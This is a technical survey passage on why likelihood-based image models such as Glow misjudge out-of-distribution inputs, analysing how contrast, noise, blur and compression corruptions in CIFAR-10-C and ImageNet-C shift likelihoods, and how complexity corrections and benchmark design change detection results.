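| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation in pixels | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| JPEG compression | Quality setting | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |

For noise, contrast and blur, the code first divides pixel values by 255, so that they lie between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise then adds an independent random number to each value and clips the result:

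x′ = clip(x + ε), where ε has mean 0 and standard deviation c

On the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the standard deviation of the added Gaussian noise ranges from about 10 to 26 in CIFAR-10-C and from about 20 to 97 in ImageNet-C.

The contrast corruption moves each pixel's colour values closer to the image's mean for each colour channel. In a photograph whose red values average 120, a pixel with a red value of 200 is 80 levels above the mean. CIFAR-10-C multiplies that distance by 0.75 at severity 1 and by 0.15 at severity 5, which gives new red values of 180 and 132. A pixel with a red value of 40 becomes 60 at severity 1 and 108 at severity 5, so the gap between the two pixels shrinks from 160 levels to 120 at severity 1 and 24 at severity 5. With the ImageNet-C constants, the gap would be 64 levels at severity 1 and 8 at severity 5. Because each channel keeps its own mean, the photograph fades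 toward its average colour, which may not be gray.

All ten contrast factors are below 1. The benchmarks never raise contrast, so they contain nothing like SVHN-C(2.0), the house numbers at double contrast.

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a disk around it. In ImageNet-C the disk covers 29 pixels at severity 1 and 317 at severity 5. For CIFAR-size images, the three smallest disks each cover a single pixel, so their only blur comes from a light smoothing step that the program applies to every disk. Gaussian blur also averages over neighbours but gives nearer pixels more weight. The JPEG corruption saves the image at a low quality setting and opens it again.

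The same severity number can mean very different amounts of change. At severity 3, the contrast corruption multiplies contrast by 0.4 in CIFAR-10-C and by 0.2 in ImageNet-C. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C is weaker than the severity 2 noise in ImageNet-C. Results at the same severity are therefore comparable only for the same corruption and the same benchmark.

### How the benchmark scores a classifier

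Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates on one corruption over the five severities. They then divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the classifier's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes easy and hard corruptions more comparable. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the resulting corruption errors over the 15 main types. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate classifier, has an mCE of 76.7% and a corruption error of 71% on contrast.

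Much of that advantage comes from ResNet-50's better accuracy on clean photographs, of which it misclassifies 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%. A second version of the score subtracts each classifier's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105% on this version, which means that corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on images preprocessed to even out local contrast lowered its mCE slightly, to 74.5%.

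These scores measure whether a classifier labels images correctly. An OOD detector instead flags images as out-of-distribution, and studies usually report its AUROC. Computing an AUROC requires deciding which images the detector should flag.

### Contrast sets made for one model

The S-C(k) sets of Zhang and colleagues have a different purpose. A corruption benchmark applies the same constants whatever model it tests. Zhang and colleagues instead picked one factor for each pair of familiar and foreign datasets, so that the foreign images would get the same likelihoods as the familiar ones. The same foreign dataset therefore needs different factors for different models:

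| Foreign dataset | Factor for a Glow trained on SVHN | Factor for a Glow trained on CelebA | Factor for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | None | Familiar data |
| CelebA | 0.08 | Familiar data | 0.3 |
| SVHN | Familiar data | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 pixels | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Uniform random pixels | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.02 |

The notation for contrast-scaled sets is easy to confuse with the names of benchmarks. CIFAR-10-C(0.12) is a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with their contrast multiplied by 0.12, while CIFAR-10-C is a benchmark with 19 corruptions at five severities. Similarly, one of Zhang and colleagues' tables lists an "ImageNet-C(0.2)", which appears as ImageNet32-C(0.2) in another table. This set contains small ImageNet pictures at a fifth of their original contrast and is unrelated to the ImageNet-C benchmark. The notation also leaves out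 the middle value m, so the name alone isn't enough to recreate a set.

A missing zero in the contrast factor can also produce a very different image set. For random pixels and the CIFAR-10 model, one table lists the factor as 0.02 and another lists it as 0.2. The larger value is probably a misprint, because at 0.2 the pixels are still spread evenly over about 51 gray levels. That gives them an entropy of about 5.7 bits per dimension (BPD). Their average BPD under any model can't be lower than this, so they could not match the 3.46 BPD of CIFAR-10.

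The smallest factors leave very little of the original image. Uniform random pixels range over 255 levels, and a factor of 0.008 shrinks that range to about 2. If a program scales the pixels around 128 and rounds the results, every value becomes 127, 128 or 129. The standard deviation is about 0.6 levels, compared with 10 for the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. Uniform-C(0.008) would look like a plain gray square. A detector that accepts it has failed on a nearly constant image, which is a different failure from accepting visible static.

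The factor of 0.12 for CIFAR-10 is less extreme. It changes the red value of 200 in the earlier example to about 130, close to the 132 produced by contrast severity 5 in CIFAR-10-C. The two sets contain versions of the same photographs that a person could hardly tell apart, yet a detector may have to flag one set and accept the other.

### One low-contrast cat and several correct answers

Take a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat and reduce its contrast to 15%. The literature describes this kind of change as a covariate shift, in which the look of the image changes but its class stays the same. A semantic shift brings in a class that the training data didn't contain. Whether a detector should flag the faded cat depends on what the detector is for:

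| Purpose of the test | Familiar data | Correct answer for the faded cat |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring image quality | Clean CIFAR-10 photographs | Flag it |
| Finding new classes (full-spectrum evaluation) | The ten classes of CIFAR-10 | Accept it |
| Catching a classifier's mistakes | The ten classes of CIFAR-10 | Accept it if the classifier still answers "cat" |
| Stress-testing a detector's score | SVHN house numbers | Flag it, as at normal contrast |

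Published work has used several of these rules. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) traces the first use of covariate shift in OOD detection to a 2020 paper on Generalized ODIN, which treated all covariate-shifted images as out-of-distribution. A later group counted them all as in-distribution, arguing that a model should generalize to them. A third rule, failure detection, counts only the images the classifier gets right as in-distribution, because it is useful to reject an image the classifier would get wrong.

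The same detector decision can be right or wrong depending on whether the test counts corrupted images as out-of-distribution. Lowering contrast raises the likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, so a detector that flags only low likelihoods will accept a faded photo of a cat. This is a mistake if the detector is meant to monitor image quality, but it is correct in full-spectrum evaluation, which treats corrupted images of known classes as in-distribution. A typicality test also flags unusually high likelihoods, so if the photo's likelihood rises far enough, the test will flag it and both verdicts will be reversed. Neither detector's decision depends on the model recognising the cat.

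*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, proposes a formal definition in which one distribution is out-of-distribution with respect to another if some region contains nearly all of the first's probability and almost none of the second's. Taken literally, this includes familiar photographs under heavy noise, because clean photographs practically never fall in the same region as the noisy ones. For image classification, however, the benchmark uses labels to decide what counts as out-of-distribution. A blurry photograph of a dog is in-distribution because a classifier should still recognise the dog.

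A density model trained without labels can't apply that rule by itself. It learns which pixel patterns are common, but not that lowering the contrast of a cat photo preserves its class while replacing the cat with a house number doesn't. By the definition used for density models, a corrupted test set does come from another distribution. Whether to accept it depends on the detector's purpose, so the designer has to build in that choice through labels, altered training images or a different score.

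### Corrupted images as inputs to flag

An object detector, a model that finds and labels objects in a picture, may find nothing in a badly blurred street scene, so its output looks the same as for an empty street. Flagging degraded images is useful for this reason. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks the condition of the image separately from the objects in it.

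One monitor uses a small network attached to the internal features of an object detector. The network is trained on photographs with random combinations of blur, noise, compression and similar edits, and it outputs a vector for each one. Training moves the vectors of different photographs closer together if they have the same combination of edits and further apart if they don't, so the vectors depend mainly on the condition of the image. The monitor averages the vectors of clean training photographs and scores a new image by the cosine distance between its vector and that average.

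The main test uses COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The clean validation photographs count as in-distribution, and the monitor should flag versions altered with ImageNet-C-style corruptions at five severities. In the mixed test, each photograph keeps the same type of corruption at all five severities, so differences in score between severities can't come from the picture or the corruption type. The test corruptions differ from the edits used in training. The researchers tried the monitor with four object detectors and compared it with several alternatives, including normalizing flows trained on internal features.

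Becker and colleagues report strong separation between clean and degraded images, and consistent behaviour across the object detectors and other datasets. Photographs with different corruptions also formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the vectors. The plot is weaker evidence because it shows 100 photographs at severity 5, where the corruptions are easiest to tell apart.

The study also explains why an ordinary OOD detector may monitor image quality poorly. It can flag a clean picture of an unfamiliar place and miss a degraded picture whose low-level statistics resemble the training data. Low contrast can cause a likelihood-based detector to miss degraded pictures in this way. A monitor trained to respond to degradation does not rely on the likelihood, but it does not directly detect whether the image contains a new class.

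### Corrupted images as familiar inputs

Full-spectrum evaluation counts corrupted images of familiar classes as in-distribution, so a detector must separate new classes from both clean and corrupted images of familiar ones. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that existing methods were nearly perfect on a classic benchmark built around MNIST but became much worse when the corrupted images were added to the in-distribution set.

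The same study tested a score based only on statistics from the early layers of a network, which respond to low-level properties of an image. On the classic benchmark, this score beat all earlier methods and was close to perfect. A detector could do very well there without recognising any new class, because the foreign datasets looked different at the pixel level. A likelihood detector can benefit in the same way when a foreign dataset is noisier than the training images.

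*OpenOOD v1.5* extends the evaluation to large photographs. Its ImageNet test has 45,000 clean familiar images. The full-spectrum version adds 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, about 133 from each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. It also adds ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in other styles, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set. The out-of-distribution images stay the same, so any change in the AUROC comes from the added familiar images.

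The benchmark covers about 40 methods, and full-spectrum detection was a significant challenge for all the approaches tested. Even on the standard test, scoring images by a ResNet-50's highest class probability gives an AUROC of only 76.0% on the harder new classes and 85.2% on the easier ones. ASH, which modifies the network's internal activations, reaches 78.2% and 95.7%.

Some training methods designed to make classifiers robust to altered images also improved detection. AugMix, which trains a classifier on mixtures of edited versions of each photograph, raised ASH's result from 78.2% to 82.2% on the harder classes. But training on images in altered styles slightly lowered the result for the highest class probability, from 76.0% to 75.8%. The methods in the main comparison all build on classifiers, so these figures don't show how a pixel-level density model such as Glow would perform.

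A full-spectrum AUROC can also hide a severe failure on the corrupted images. The AUROC is an average over pairs, so its value for a mixture is the weighted average of the values for its parts. A detector that scores 90% with the 45,000 clean images and only 50% with the 10,000 corrupted ones would score 82.7% on the two sets combined. Separate figures for clean and corrupted images, preferably for each corruption and severity, would reveal the failure.

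*ImageNet-OOD* found that the corruptions in ImageNet-C shifted the scores of every detector it tested. The detectors scored corrupted photographs of familiar classes as more out-of-distribution than images of new classes. A threshold strict enough to reject the new classes would therefore also reject many corrupted photographs that full-spectrum evaluation requires the detector to accept.

The out-of-distribution images in a test also need to be chosen carefully. OpenOOD leaves out two older datasets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because visible artifacts made them trivial to detect. It also pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, since both come from the same collection of small photographs and differ very little in low-level appearance. That similarity probably explains why the typicality test missed most CIFAR-100 batches.

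### Corruption as a stress on the score

A corrupted set can also test whether a detector's score is stable when an image is edited in a way that doesn't change the correct answer. For example, a cat is out-of-distribution for a model trained on house numbers at any contrast, so a detector that flags it at normal contrast but accepts it at 12% fails the test. The S-C(k) sets are a severe version of this test because the researcher picks the factor expected to harm detection the most.

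In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Adaptive Computer Vision* (2023), Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and colleagues ran a version of the test with a real camera. They trained a normalizing flow on features that an object detector had extracted from COCO photographs. They then pointed a fixed camera at one scene and randomly varied seven settings, including contrast, brightness, exposure and sharpness. They took 10,000 pictures with the ceiling lights on and 10,000 with them off. The log-likelihoods varied widely even though the scene stayed the same. Because all seven settings varied together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of contrast.

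The researchers then used this sensitivity to tune a camera, with a search program adjusting it to maximize the log-likelihood in 13 difficult scenes. Compared with the default settings, this raised the object detector's mean average precision, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, by 0.039 on average. The individual changes ranged from a loss of 0.289 to a gain of 0.578, so a higher likelihood did not reliably mean that a particular picture was easier to interpret. A score that responds to contrast can be useful for adjusting a camera, but the same response can push a familiar scene over the threshold when the score is used to find new objects.

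Hendrycks and Dietterich also built a benchmark for stability, ImageNet-P, which turns each photograph into sequences of more than 30 slightly different frames. It measures how often a classifier changes its answer from one frame to the next. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer in 15.6% of steps when the image was gradually rescaled. One could count changes in a detector's decision to flag or accept in the same way, without having to settle whether each altered frame is out-of-distribution. However, a detector that accepts everything would never change its decision, so this measure would need to be paired with a second test.

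## How noise, blur and other corruptions move the likelihood

A contrast change multiplies all differences between pixels by the same factor. Noise, blur and compression change those differences unevenly, and their effect on the likelihood depends mostly on whether pixels become easier or harder to predict from their neighbours.

An autoregressive model's negative log-likelihood for an image is the sum of its prediction losses for each pixel value. In a photograph, the nearest pixels usually predict the next one best. Most of the 3,072 losses in a 32×32 colour image therefore depend on local smoothness, and a model can keep them low without recognising a cat or a house number. The likelihoods from normalizing flows also depend on local smoothness, because of the flows' coupling layers.

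### How a flow predicts hidden pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined coupling layers one at a time, mostly in RealNVP, a flow that preceded Glow. From the copied part of the image, each layer's network computes a shift t and a log-scale s for every remaining value x:

y = (x + t) · exp(s)

The s values add to the volume term, so training pushes s up. But a large s also makes y larger, and a longer latent vector lowers the latent term. The layer can avoid lowering the latent term only if −t is close to x, which means the network has predicted the hidden pixel from the visible ones.

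A simplified case shows how much a good prediction raises the likelihood. Suppose y goes straight into a standard Gaussian latent vector, and let e be the root-mean-square error of the prediction. Apart from a constant, the pixel adds s − ½e² exp(2s) to the average log-likelihood. This is largest when exp(s) = 1/e, where it equals −log e − ½. Reducing the error from 20 gray levels to 2 therefore adds log 10 (2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits) for a single pixel value. In a flat sky, a similar gain is possible at nearly every pixel, whatever else is in the picture.

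The standard checkerboard mask surrounds every hidden pixel with visible ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP with this mask on FashionMNIST and plotted the shifts and scales that its networks produced. The networks also predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although the model was not trained on digits. The scales were especially large in black backgrounds and other patches of a single colour. A larger RealNVP trained on ImageNet gave similar results on celebrity faces. Glow splits its input by channel instead, but an earlier step puts neighbouring pixels in different channels, so its networks can also predict pixels from their neighbours.

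Kirichenko and colleagues then used masks that hide the whole top or bottom half of an image, so that most hidden pixels have no visible neighbours. In a three-layer flow trained on FashionMNIST, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the second and third layers reconstructed the halves hidden from them almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits. A network trained only on clothing can't guess the top of a 7 from its bottom, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. The researchers call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

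Two changes to the network make such shortcuts harder. A cycle-mask divides the image into quarters and updates each quarter from the previous one, so information has to pass through several layers before it returns to its own quarter. A bottleneck compresses the network's features into a list of numbers too short to hold a copy of the image.

On FashionMNIST, both changes gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. An ordinary RealNVP has an AUROC of only 10.8% on that pair. Bottlenecks of 10 and 50 numbers separated the datasets better than one of 100. The changes also helped a flow trained on CelebA, but SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood than the faces. Local prediction therefore explains a good part of the reversal, but the results on faces mean there may be other causes. The researchers show these comparisons as histograms, so the size of the improvement is hard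 to judge.

Lack of capacity does not explain why flows fail to detect out-of-distribution images. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two completely. But it still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so the training did not make it a general out-of-distribution detector.

If flows assign high likelihood mainly to locally smooth images, a familiar photograph with a little noise should get a lower likelihood than a smooth picture of something else. Kirichenko and colleagues illustrated this with a diagram in which the flow's high-density region contains house numbers but excludes slightly noisy versions of the training faces. They didn't test this prediction on corrupted images.

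### Measured effects of each corruption

In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) trained one Glow model on clean CIFAR-10 images and another on ImageNet200, a 200-class set of photographs at 64×64 pixels. They then computed likelihoods for corrupted versions of the images, covering a full set of corruptions at all five severities.

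The table gives the AUROC of a detector that flags images with low likelihoods, so a value below 50% means corrupted images tend to have higher likelihoods than clean test images.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | ImageNet200-C, severity 1 | ImageNet200-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 100.0 |
| Shot noise | 99.9 | 100.0 | 66.1 | 99.3 |
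| Impulse noise | 99.5 | 100.0 | 69.2 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 44.3 | 5.2 | – | – |
| Defocus blur | 44.2 | 9.3 | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| Motion blur | 34.2 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 10.6 |
| Zoom blur | 27.7 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| Frosted glass | 87.8 | 82.8 | 50.2 | 6.5 |
| Fog | 44.7 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 4.0 |
| Snow | 63.0 | 71.1 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Frost | 74.0 | 84.3 | 41.9 | 44.6 |
| Brightness | 57.9 | 73.6 | 38.0 | 48.2 |
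| Contrast | 39.2 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Saturation | 23.9 | 92.2 | – | – |
| Pixelation | 57.1 | 67.0 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| JPEG compression | 49.3 | 36.2 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Elastic transformation | 38.9 | 51.5 | 23.8 | 21.5 |

The training objective for these Glow models also penalized steep slopes of the log-likelihood around the training images, so the effects may differ in size from those in an ordinary Glow.

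No density model can predict independent noise, so the average negative log-likelihood of noisy images is at least the entropy of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of c gray levels, that entropy is about log₂(4.13c) bits per dimension (BPD). The mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has c ≈ 10.2, so the noisy images must average at least 5.4 BPD, apart from a small reduction due to clipping. The strongest raises this limit to 6.7 BPD. Clean CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 BPD under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model. Any good density model should therefore detect the noise almost perfectly, as in the table. Even a model trained on noisy photographs would need at least 5.4 BPD for them.

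Noise lowers the likelihood most in smooth parts of an image, where the model predicts each pixel with a narrow distribution. If the model predicts a pixel with a Gaussian of width w, noise of size c adds an average of c²/(2w²) nats to that pixel's negative log-likelihood. With c = 10 levels, that is about 8 bits where w is 3 levels but only 0.18 bits where w is 20.

Blur has a more gradual effect because, if the model's predicted width stays the same, even a perfect prediction raises the log-likelihood by only ½ nat (0.72 bits) compared with a typical error. Larger gains require the model to predict a narrower range when the neighbouring pixels look smooth, which flows and autoregressive models learn to do. Gaussian blur steadily lowers the AUROC on CIFAR-10-C from 44.3% to 5.2%. Even the light smoothing in the first three severities of defocus blur lowers it from 44.2% to 21.0%.

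Frosted glass blur is an exception on CIFAR-10-C, where it lowers the likelihood. It swaps nearby pixels at random as well as blurring them, and the swaps make small images less predictable. In the larger ImageNet200 images, the blur has the larger effect at high severity. Pixelation also lowers the likelihood on CIFAR-10-C, although it removes detail, possibly because it shrinks the images by at most about a third before enlarging them again. This repeats some rows and columns but not others, which produces jagged edges.

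Fog, which adds a bright haze and reduces contrast, raises the likelihood on both benchmarks. Snow and frost add flecks and crystals with sharp edges, which lower the likelihood on CIFAR-10-C.

The saturation corruption has opposite effects at different severities because the first two severity levels reduce saturation and the last three increase it. The AUROC is 23.9% and 12.1% when saturation is reduced, and 69.4%, 88.0% and 92.2% when it is increased. In a nearly gray image, the red, green and blue values of a pixel are almost equal, so each helps to predict the other two.

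On CIFAR-10-C, brighter images have moderately lower likelihoods. This is harder to explain by local prediction alone, because adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the differences between neighbours unchanged. The reason may be that very bright photographs are rarer in the training set.

JPEG compression discards fine detail but adds faint edges between blocks of pixels. On CIFAR-10-C, their effects on the likelihood nearly cancel at severity 1, and the loss of detail has the larger effect at higher severities. On ImageNet200-C, compression raises the likelihood strongly at every severity.

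Elastic transformation, which stretches and shifts small regions, is the only geometric change in the two benchmarks. It mostly raises the likelihood, probably because interpolating between pixels averages them slightly. The benchmarks don't include rotation, mirroring or cropping. Mirroring keeps the same pixels next to each other, so it should have little effect if the likelihood depends mainly on local prediction. Rotation by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees requires interpolation, so it should act like a slight blur.

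### A shift that severity doesn't explain

On ImageNet200-C, even very mild corruptions raise the likelihood. This is surprising for brightness, because the AUROC should approach 50% as the edit gets weaker. From severity 5 to severity 1, it falls from 73.6% to 57.9% on CIFAR-10-C, as expected, but on ImageNet200-C it moves away from 50%, from 48.2% to 38.0%. Extra brightness therefore lowers the likelihood on both benchmarks, but something else seems to have raised the likelihood of the ImageNet200-C images.

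JPEG compression of the stored ImageNet-C files is probably a cause, since it raises the likelihood. Resizing the images could have a similar effect. Both steps also remove some of the noise, which would help explain why mild Gaussian noise is much harder to detect on ImageNet200-C.

Averaged over all corruptions, the AUROC is 58.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 36.2% on ImageNet200-C. Viviers and colleagues offer another explanation for this drop, which is that ImageNet200-C has fewer kinds of noise. But noise accounts for 4 of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and 3 of the 15 in ImageNet200-C, about a fifth of each, so the mix of corruptions can't account for such a large drop.

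The detector averages 58.8%, but it is nearly perfect on noise and ranks strongly faded photographs as more familiar than clean ones.

Another of their models, CovariateFlow, learns only the fine detail of a photograph, given a blurred copy of it. Its likelihoods mostly move in the same directions as Glow's. On CIFAR-10-C, both models have an average AUROC of 100% for Gaussian noise. For Gaussian blur, the average is 16.2% for CovariateFlow and 19.0% for Glow, and for contrast it is 10.4% and 17.2%. Fine detail alone is therefore enough to produce the pattern. CovariateFlow also gives an SVHN image a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 image in nearly every pair, with an AUROC of 0.3%.

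Viviers and colleagues also tested a VAE and a diffusion model, but their scores for these models include measures of reconstruction quality, so they are not pure likelihoods. The VAE's score showed the same pattern as the flows' scores, with an AUROC of 85.7% for Gaussian noise, 22.5% for Gaussian blur and 6.3% for contrast. In the better of its two versions, the diffusion model's reconstruction error tended to be higher for blurred photographs than for clean ones (71.0%), but it barely distinguished photographs with altered contrast from clean ones (47.2%).

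### Likelihood and compressed size

Noise makes an image file harder to compress and blur makes it easier, so the size of the compressed file might predict the likelihood. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, tested this on 12 datasets, including two they made themselves from random pixels and from images of a single colour. They resized everything to 32×32 pixels with three colour channels. Their measure of complexity is

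L(x) = (size of the compressed image in bits) / d

They used three lossless formats: PNG, JPEG2000 and the newer FLIF. Lossless compression keeps every pixel value, so the file has to encode noise and fine texture exactly.

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the highest likelihoods to single-colour images, followed by three datasets with large black backgrounds. It assigned the lowest to random pixels, followed by traffic signs and small ImageNet photographs. The correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compression format, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST.

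These correlations pool images from all 12 datasets, which range from single-colour images to random pixels. That range makes a strong correlation easy to get, and the correlation could be much weaker among ordinary photographs. For SVHN, compressed size alone, used as a detector, gives an AUROC of 7.7% and Glow's likelihood gives 8.3%, so they fail in the same way. For CelebA, compressed size gives 41.4% and the likelihood gives 62.1%, so the likelihood contains some information about faces that compressed size lacks.

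In a controlled experiment, Serrà and colleagues divided images of random pixels into blocks and replaced each block with its average colour. The block width ranged from 1 pixel, which leaves the image unchanged, to 32, which turns it into a single colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew and the images became simpler. Because only the block size differed between the sets, they concluded that complexity strongly affects the likelihood.

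Averaging over blocks κ pixels wide also lowers the contrast, because the mean of κ² independent values has a standard deviation κ times smaller than that of a single value. Random pixels have a standard deviation of about 74 gray levels, so the averages of blocks of width 8 have a standard deviation of only about 9, and an image made of one block is almost exactly mid-gray. Unless a program stretches the values afterwards, larger blocks make the image smoother and reduce its contrast. Both changes raise the likelihood, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

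### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues turned the relationship into a corrected score:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

A high S suggests that an image is out of distribution. A general-purpose compressor that encodes an image in n bits in effect gives it a probability of 2 to the power −n, so S is a log-likelihood ratio between the compressor and the trained model, divided by d. The trained model should give familiar images a much higher probability than the compressor does, and the gap should be smaller for unfamiliar images.

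This example shows how the subtraction changes the ranking. The first column of numbers uses Nalisnick and colleagues' results for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, but the compressed sizes are made up.

| Image | Bits under Glow | Compressed size in bits | Difference | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average CIFAR-10 photograph | 10,640 | 13,500 | −2,860 | −0.93 |
| Average SVHN house number | 7,340 | 8,900 | −1,560 | −0.51 |
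| Uniform gray image | 1,810 | 100 | 1,710 | 0.56 |

Likelihood alone ranks the gray image as the most familiar and the photograph as the least. S reverses this order because Glow uses 1,810 bits to encode the gray image, whereas a compressor uses almost none.

Serrà and colleagues suggest zero as one possible threshold, which would flag any image that the compressor encodes in fewer bits than the model does. In this example, that rule would accept the house number, because a model trained on photographs can encode other photographs in fewer bits than a general-purpose compressor. They also suggest setting the threshold from the scores of the training images, which could separate the two.

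With Glow and FLIF, S raised the AUROC from 8.3% to 95.0% on SVHN, from 62.1% to 86.3% on CelebA, and from 58.2% to 73.6% on CIFAR-100. But these figures come from comparing foreign images with the model's training images. When unseen CIFAR-10 photographs replaced the foreign images, S reached 61.8% instead of the ideal 50%, so part of the CIFAR-100 result may come from the difference between training images and new ones.

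The choice of compressor also matters. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, S detected MNIST with an AUROC of 99.7% using FLIF, 84.1% using PNG and 49.3% using JPEG2000. The correction made some results worse. For PixelCNN++, a refined PixelCNN, S with FLIF lowered the AUROC on small ImageNet photographs from 64.2% to 58.9%.

The subtraction can also overcorrect on noisy images, because noise makes the compressed file larger too. Viviers and colleagues used the same formula with PNG and a VAE trained to give more weight to high-frequency detail. The AUROC for Gaussian noise was only 10.9%, so the score usually ranked a noisy photograph as more familiar than a clean one.

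### Complexity and the latent space

Compressed size predicts the likelihood but doesn't explain how a flow assigns higher density to simpler images. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* looks for an explanation in the latent space and tests five architectures: Glow, constant-volume Glow, iResNet, ResFlow and IDF. iResNet and ResFlow build invertible functions from residual networks and limit how much they can stretch distances. IDF maps integers to integers and has no volume term.

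The tests used block-averaged random images like those of Serrà and colleagues, and 1,024 CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers made the photographs simpler by averaging blocks, or more complex by adding weak noise to small patches. They measured complexity with JPEG2000. For all five flows and both kinds of images, simpler images had shorter latent vectors and therefore a higher latent density, which raises log p(x). In the three flows whose volume term can vary, that term also rose, raising log p(x) further.

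The paper's explanation starts with a small ball of radius ε around an image's latent vector. The images that the flow generates from points in this ball should resemble the original. If the original is simple, they should also differ little from one another. The paper combines these ideas in an inequality:

(ε²/λ²)(1 − P) ≤ C · exp(L(x))

P is the probability of the ball, λ is the most that the flow stretches distances near the image, and C is a constant. As the complexity L(x) falls, the right side shrinks, and once the left side reaches that limit, it has to shrink too. This can happen if P rises, which the paper interprets as a move toward the dense centre of the latent space, or if λ rises, which allows a larger volume term. The paper calls the pull toward the centre "density concentration attraction for simpleness".

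The measured pattern is better established than the inequality's explanation for it. The exponential on the right-hand side comes from experiments with six source images and two Glow models. Also, a small ball in 3,072 dimensions has a probability of practically zero, whether at the centre or on the shell where typical samples fall, so the factor 1 − P is almost 1 in both places. A rise in λ could therefore satisfy the inequality without any move toward the centre.

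The paper proposes that a flow would normally map out-of-distribution images outside the typical shell, but that simplicity pulls them back toward its centre. SVHN's images of house numbers are simple enough to land on the shell, which would explain why the annulus test struggles to detect them. In the paper's Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the latent vectors of both datasets had lengths close to the theoretical 55.4, and the annulus test reached an AUROC of 47.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Nobody can observe where SVHN would have landed without the pull, so that part of the explanation is a conjecture.

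### When two changes cancel

Unpredictable pixels lower the likelihood, while smoothness and low contrast raise it, so an image that combines them can get an ordinary score. This happens with some of the block-averaged random images. With the same Glow, the annulus test detects full random noise perfectly because its latent vectors are too long. It also detects blocks of width 8 (AUROC 91.7%) and single-colour images (99.97%), because their latent vectors are too short. But the AUROC drops to 57.3% for blocks of width 2 and 36.9% for blocks of width 4. The images at width 4 look like coarse coloured mosaics, yet they tend to lie closer to the expected shell than real photographs do.

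The full likelihood under PixelCNN++ has a similar crossing point. The published AUROCs for this model seem to be computed by scoring higher likelihoods as more out-of-distribution, since SVHN reaches 83.4%. If so, mosaics with blocks of width 2 almost always have lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs, and mosaics with blocks of width 8 almost always have higher ones. At width 4, the mosaic has the higher likelihood in about 36% of mosaic-photograph pairs.

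A mosaic of this kind contains very little information. It consists of 64 blocks with three colour values each, or 192 numbers. If their standard deviation is about 18 levels, each number has an entropy of roughly 6.3 bits, which comes to 1,200 bits for the image, or 0.4 BPD. PixelCNN++ assigns roughly 3 BPD to an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph. The mosaic can have a similar likelihood only because the model predicts its sharp block edges badly, and those errors add about as many bits as the photograph's natural detail would.

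A single corruption can also have effects that cancel each other. Frosted glass at severity 1 has an AUROC of 50.2% on ImageNet200-C, which is consistent with the effects of swapped pixels and blur roughly offsetting each other. An AUROC near 50% describes only the ranking across the whole set, so some photographs may still gain likelihood while others lose it.

A little noise is enough to cancel the likelihood gain from lowering an image's contrast. By the log₂ k rule, reducing CIFAR-10 photographs to 30% contrast should lower their average BPD by up to about 1.7. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.7 gray levels has an entropy of about 3.5 BPD by itself, about the same as the average BPD of clean photographs under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow. Noise of at most about 2.7 levels is therefore enough to bring the average back to that of clean photographs, however low the contrast.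 The mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C is almost four times as strong.

The actual amount of noise can be smaller still. Zhang and colleagues tested random pixels at 2% contrast, which amount to a gray image with noise of about 1.5 levels, hard to see on a screen. The likelihoods of these images matched those of CIFAR-10. A detector could still work when the average likelihoods are equal, because the likelihoods of the foreign images could be more or less spread out than those of the familiar ones.

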